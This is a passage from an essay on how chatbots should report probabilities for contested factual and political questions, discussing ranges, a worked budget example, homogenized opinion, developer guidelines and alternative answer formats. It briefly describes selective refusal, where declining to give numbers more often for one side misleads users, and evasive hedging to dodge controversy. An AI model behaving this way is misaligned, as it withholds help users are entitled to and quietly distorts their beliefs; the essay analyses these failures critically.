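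Defenders of ranges can answer that people who know both bets are coming should plan to take both. Elga objects that the second choice would then depend on what someone did about the first bet, even though the first bet no longer affects what the second is worth. His argument is a good reason not to give users a range with nothing else to guide a decision. But a chatbot can still report a range along with a best estimate, as in the earlier answer on the origin of COVID-19.

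### When "about 60%" and "40 to 80%" call for different decisions

Suppose a city can spend $10 million on a programme that will save it $20 million if it reduces burglary and nothing if it doesn't. (All the figures are invented.) The programme is worth funding if its chance of working is above 50%. At 60%, the expected gain is

0.6 × $20 million − $10 million = $2 million.

The city could also pay $0.5 million for a trial first. If "about 60%" is based on many good studies of similar programmes, the trial will hardly change the figure, and the city should skip it and fund the programme now.

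If the answer is "40 to 80%" because there is little evidence, the trial could change the decision. Say it is equally likely to move the probability to 40% or to 80%. At 80%, the city would fund the programme and expect to gain $6 million. At 40%, it would expect to lose $2 million, so it would drop the idea. The expected gain from running the trial first is

0.5 × $6 million + 0.5 × 0 − $0.5 million = $2.5 million,

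which is better than the $2 million from starting at once.

If the city had to decide today, a council that used the middle of the range would fund the programme after either answer, while one that planned for the low end would reject it after hearing "40 to 80%". If the programme cost only $6 million, the range wouldn't matter, because even a 40% chance of success would justify funding it. A chatbot that knows what a user is deciding can say whether the uncertainty affects the choice.

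### One number for millions of readers

A popular chatbot can give the same figure to millions of people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants to avoid a "homogenization of views".

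Uniform opinion can make the public's average estimate less accurate even if the chatbot is more accurate than most commentators. In an invented example, 1,000 commentators each typically miss the right probability by 20 points, and their errors are unrelated. Their average will typically miss by only 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 points. If they all switch to repeating a chatbot that misses by 10 points, most of them will become more accurate, but their average will be off by 10 points. Real commentators share many errors, particularly when they belong to the same party, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller and might be zero.

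People may also repeat the number without the reasons behind it, as many did with the CBO's estimate of job losses from a $15 minimum wage. A screenshot that shows only "35%" leaves out what the claim was, when the chatbot answered and how good the evidence was.

A published figure also gives politicians something specific to attack. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A government of either party could demand that a developer lower an estimate from 35% to 20%, and the developer might find it easier to comply.

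Vague answers can be changed under pressure too, and the change is harder to see. A developer could replace "probably" with "possibly" and few people would notice, whereas a public archive would reveal a change from 35% to 20%. Evaluators can also score a number but not a hedge, though this advantage is smaller for causal claims that never resolve.

Refusing to give a number also influences users. A user who is wrongly 90% sure of a claim will probably still be 90% sure after a refusal, and may turn to a less careful source. If a chatbot refuses more often when the evidence favours one side, it can mislead users without stating anything false. Developers can reduce the pressure towards uniform opinion by having the chatbot give the strongest reasons for a higher and a lower figure, or invite users to write down their own estimate first, though it isn't known how well either would work.

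### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October, sets out how the company's models should behave, mostly through direct instructions to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. They "shouldn’t quietly drift based on vibes", which rules out adjusting a probability to suit a user's apparent politics. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

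Users can still explicitly ask a model for a different factual stance, so a screenshot of a percentage is weak evidence of the model's usual answer unless it also shows the instructions.

In its constitution for Claude, released on 21 January 2026 (Azar 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*), Anthropic asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic treats "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy" as a breach of honesty.

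On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be fair to people across the spectrum, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer political opinions. It also wants Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. A model could use that last instruction as an excuse to be vague about a contested empirical claim, which the honesty rules forbid. It can follow both the instruction and the rules by giving a probability, then the best arguments for a higher one and for a lower one.

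In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic designed the test but released it so that other developers could repeat it. The company defines "even-handedness" as treating opposing views with equal depth and engagement, which a model could do while giving badly calibrated probabilities.

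In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic asks for answers that help people "reach their own conclusions rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint", which someone could read as a reason to avoid numbers. A 35% probability of job losses from a wage rise influences what a reader believes about employment, as any factual answer would, but it leaves the reader to decide whether the rise was worth the risk.

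Neither the constitution nor OpenAI's March article requires models to give percentages. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so these documents are evidence of what the companies want, not of how well calibrated their models are.

### Choosing among the alternatives

The examples below are invented answers to questions about the minimum wage.

| Type of answer | Example | When it is defensible | Main weakness |
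|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "35%" | The claim is precise, the evidence is good, and the model has been accurate on similar claims | Can hide thin evidence |
| Range with a best estimate | "About 35%, and anything from 20% to 45% is reasonable" | There is relevant evidence, but it is thin or informed people read it differently | Can be so wide that it tells users little |
| Words with a stated range | "Unlikely (20–45%)" | Users may skip a bare number or find it hard to interpret | Users may remember only the word |
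| Attributed estimates | "The CBO expects larger losses than Arindrajit Dube's review implies" | Careful published estimates exist, or the model's own record is unknown | The choice of sources can be slanted |
| Conditional estimate | "45% if the published studies are representative, 25% if journals favour findings of job losses" | The answer depends heavily on one disputed assumption | People may quote only the half they like |
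| Explained refusal | "Whether the rise was fair is a question of values, but I can estimate its effect on jobs" | The question is about values, is too vague, or asks the model to judge a person by group statistics | Can become a way to avoid controversy |

A developer could make every range easy to defend by having the model always answer "5% to 95%". If the model must also give a best estimate, evaluators can score it and users can act on it.

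Instead of a single number, a chatbot can use a word such as "unlikely" with a stated probability range, as the UN climate panel and the American intelligence agencies do. Their scales define "unlikely" differently, so the chatbot has to give the range each time.

Attributing estimates to named sources suits users who distrust the chatbot's maker, since they can judge the CBO or Dube for themselves. But quoting one source from each side can make weak research look as good as strong research. The chatbot should explain how the methods behind the estimates differ and, if its track record justifies doing so, say which estimate it finds more convincing.

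A conditional estimate is the most direct answer to Manski, because it states the assumption. A user who gives each assumption in the table's example a 50% chance gets 35% overall. One who is 80% sure that journals favour findings of job losses gets 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 25% = 29%. The two users can then see that they disagree about the journals and look for evidence on that.

A model should refuse to give a number only for a reason that would apply whichever party the answer helped. Unless better studies have appeared since, the National Research Council's conclusion would justify declining to give a probability that the death penalty deters murder, or giving a very wide range, but heated disagreement between the parties would not. Developers can check for favouritism by pairing questions that have equally good evidence but whose likely answers favour opposite sides, then comparing how often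 the model refuses each.
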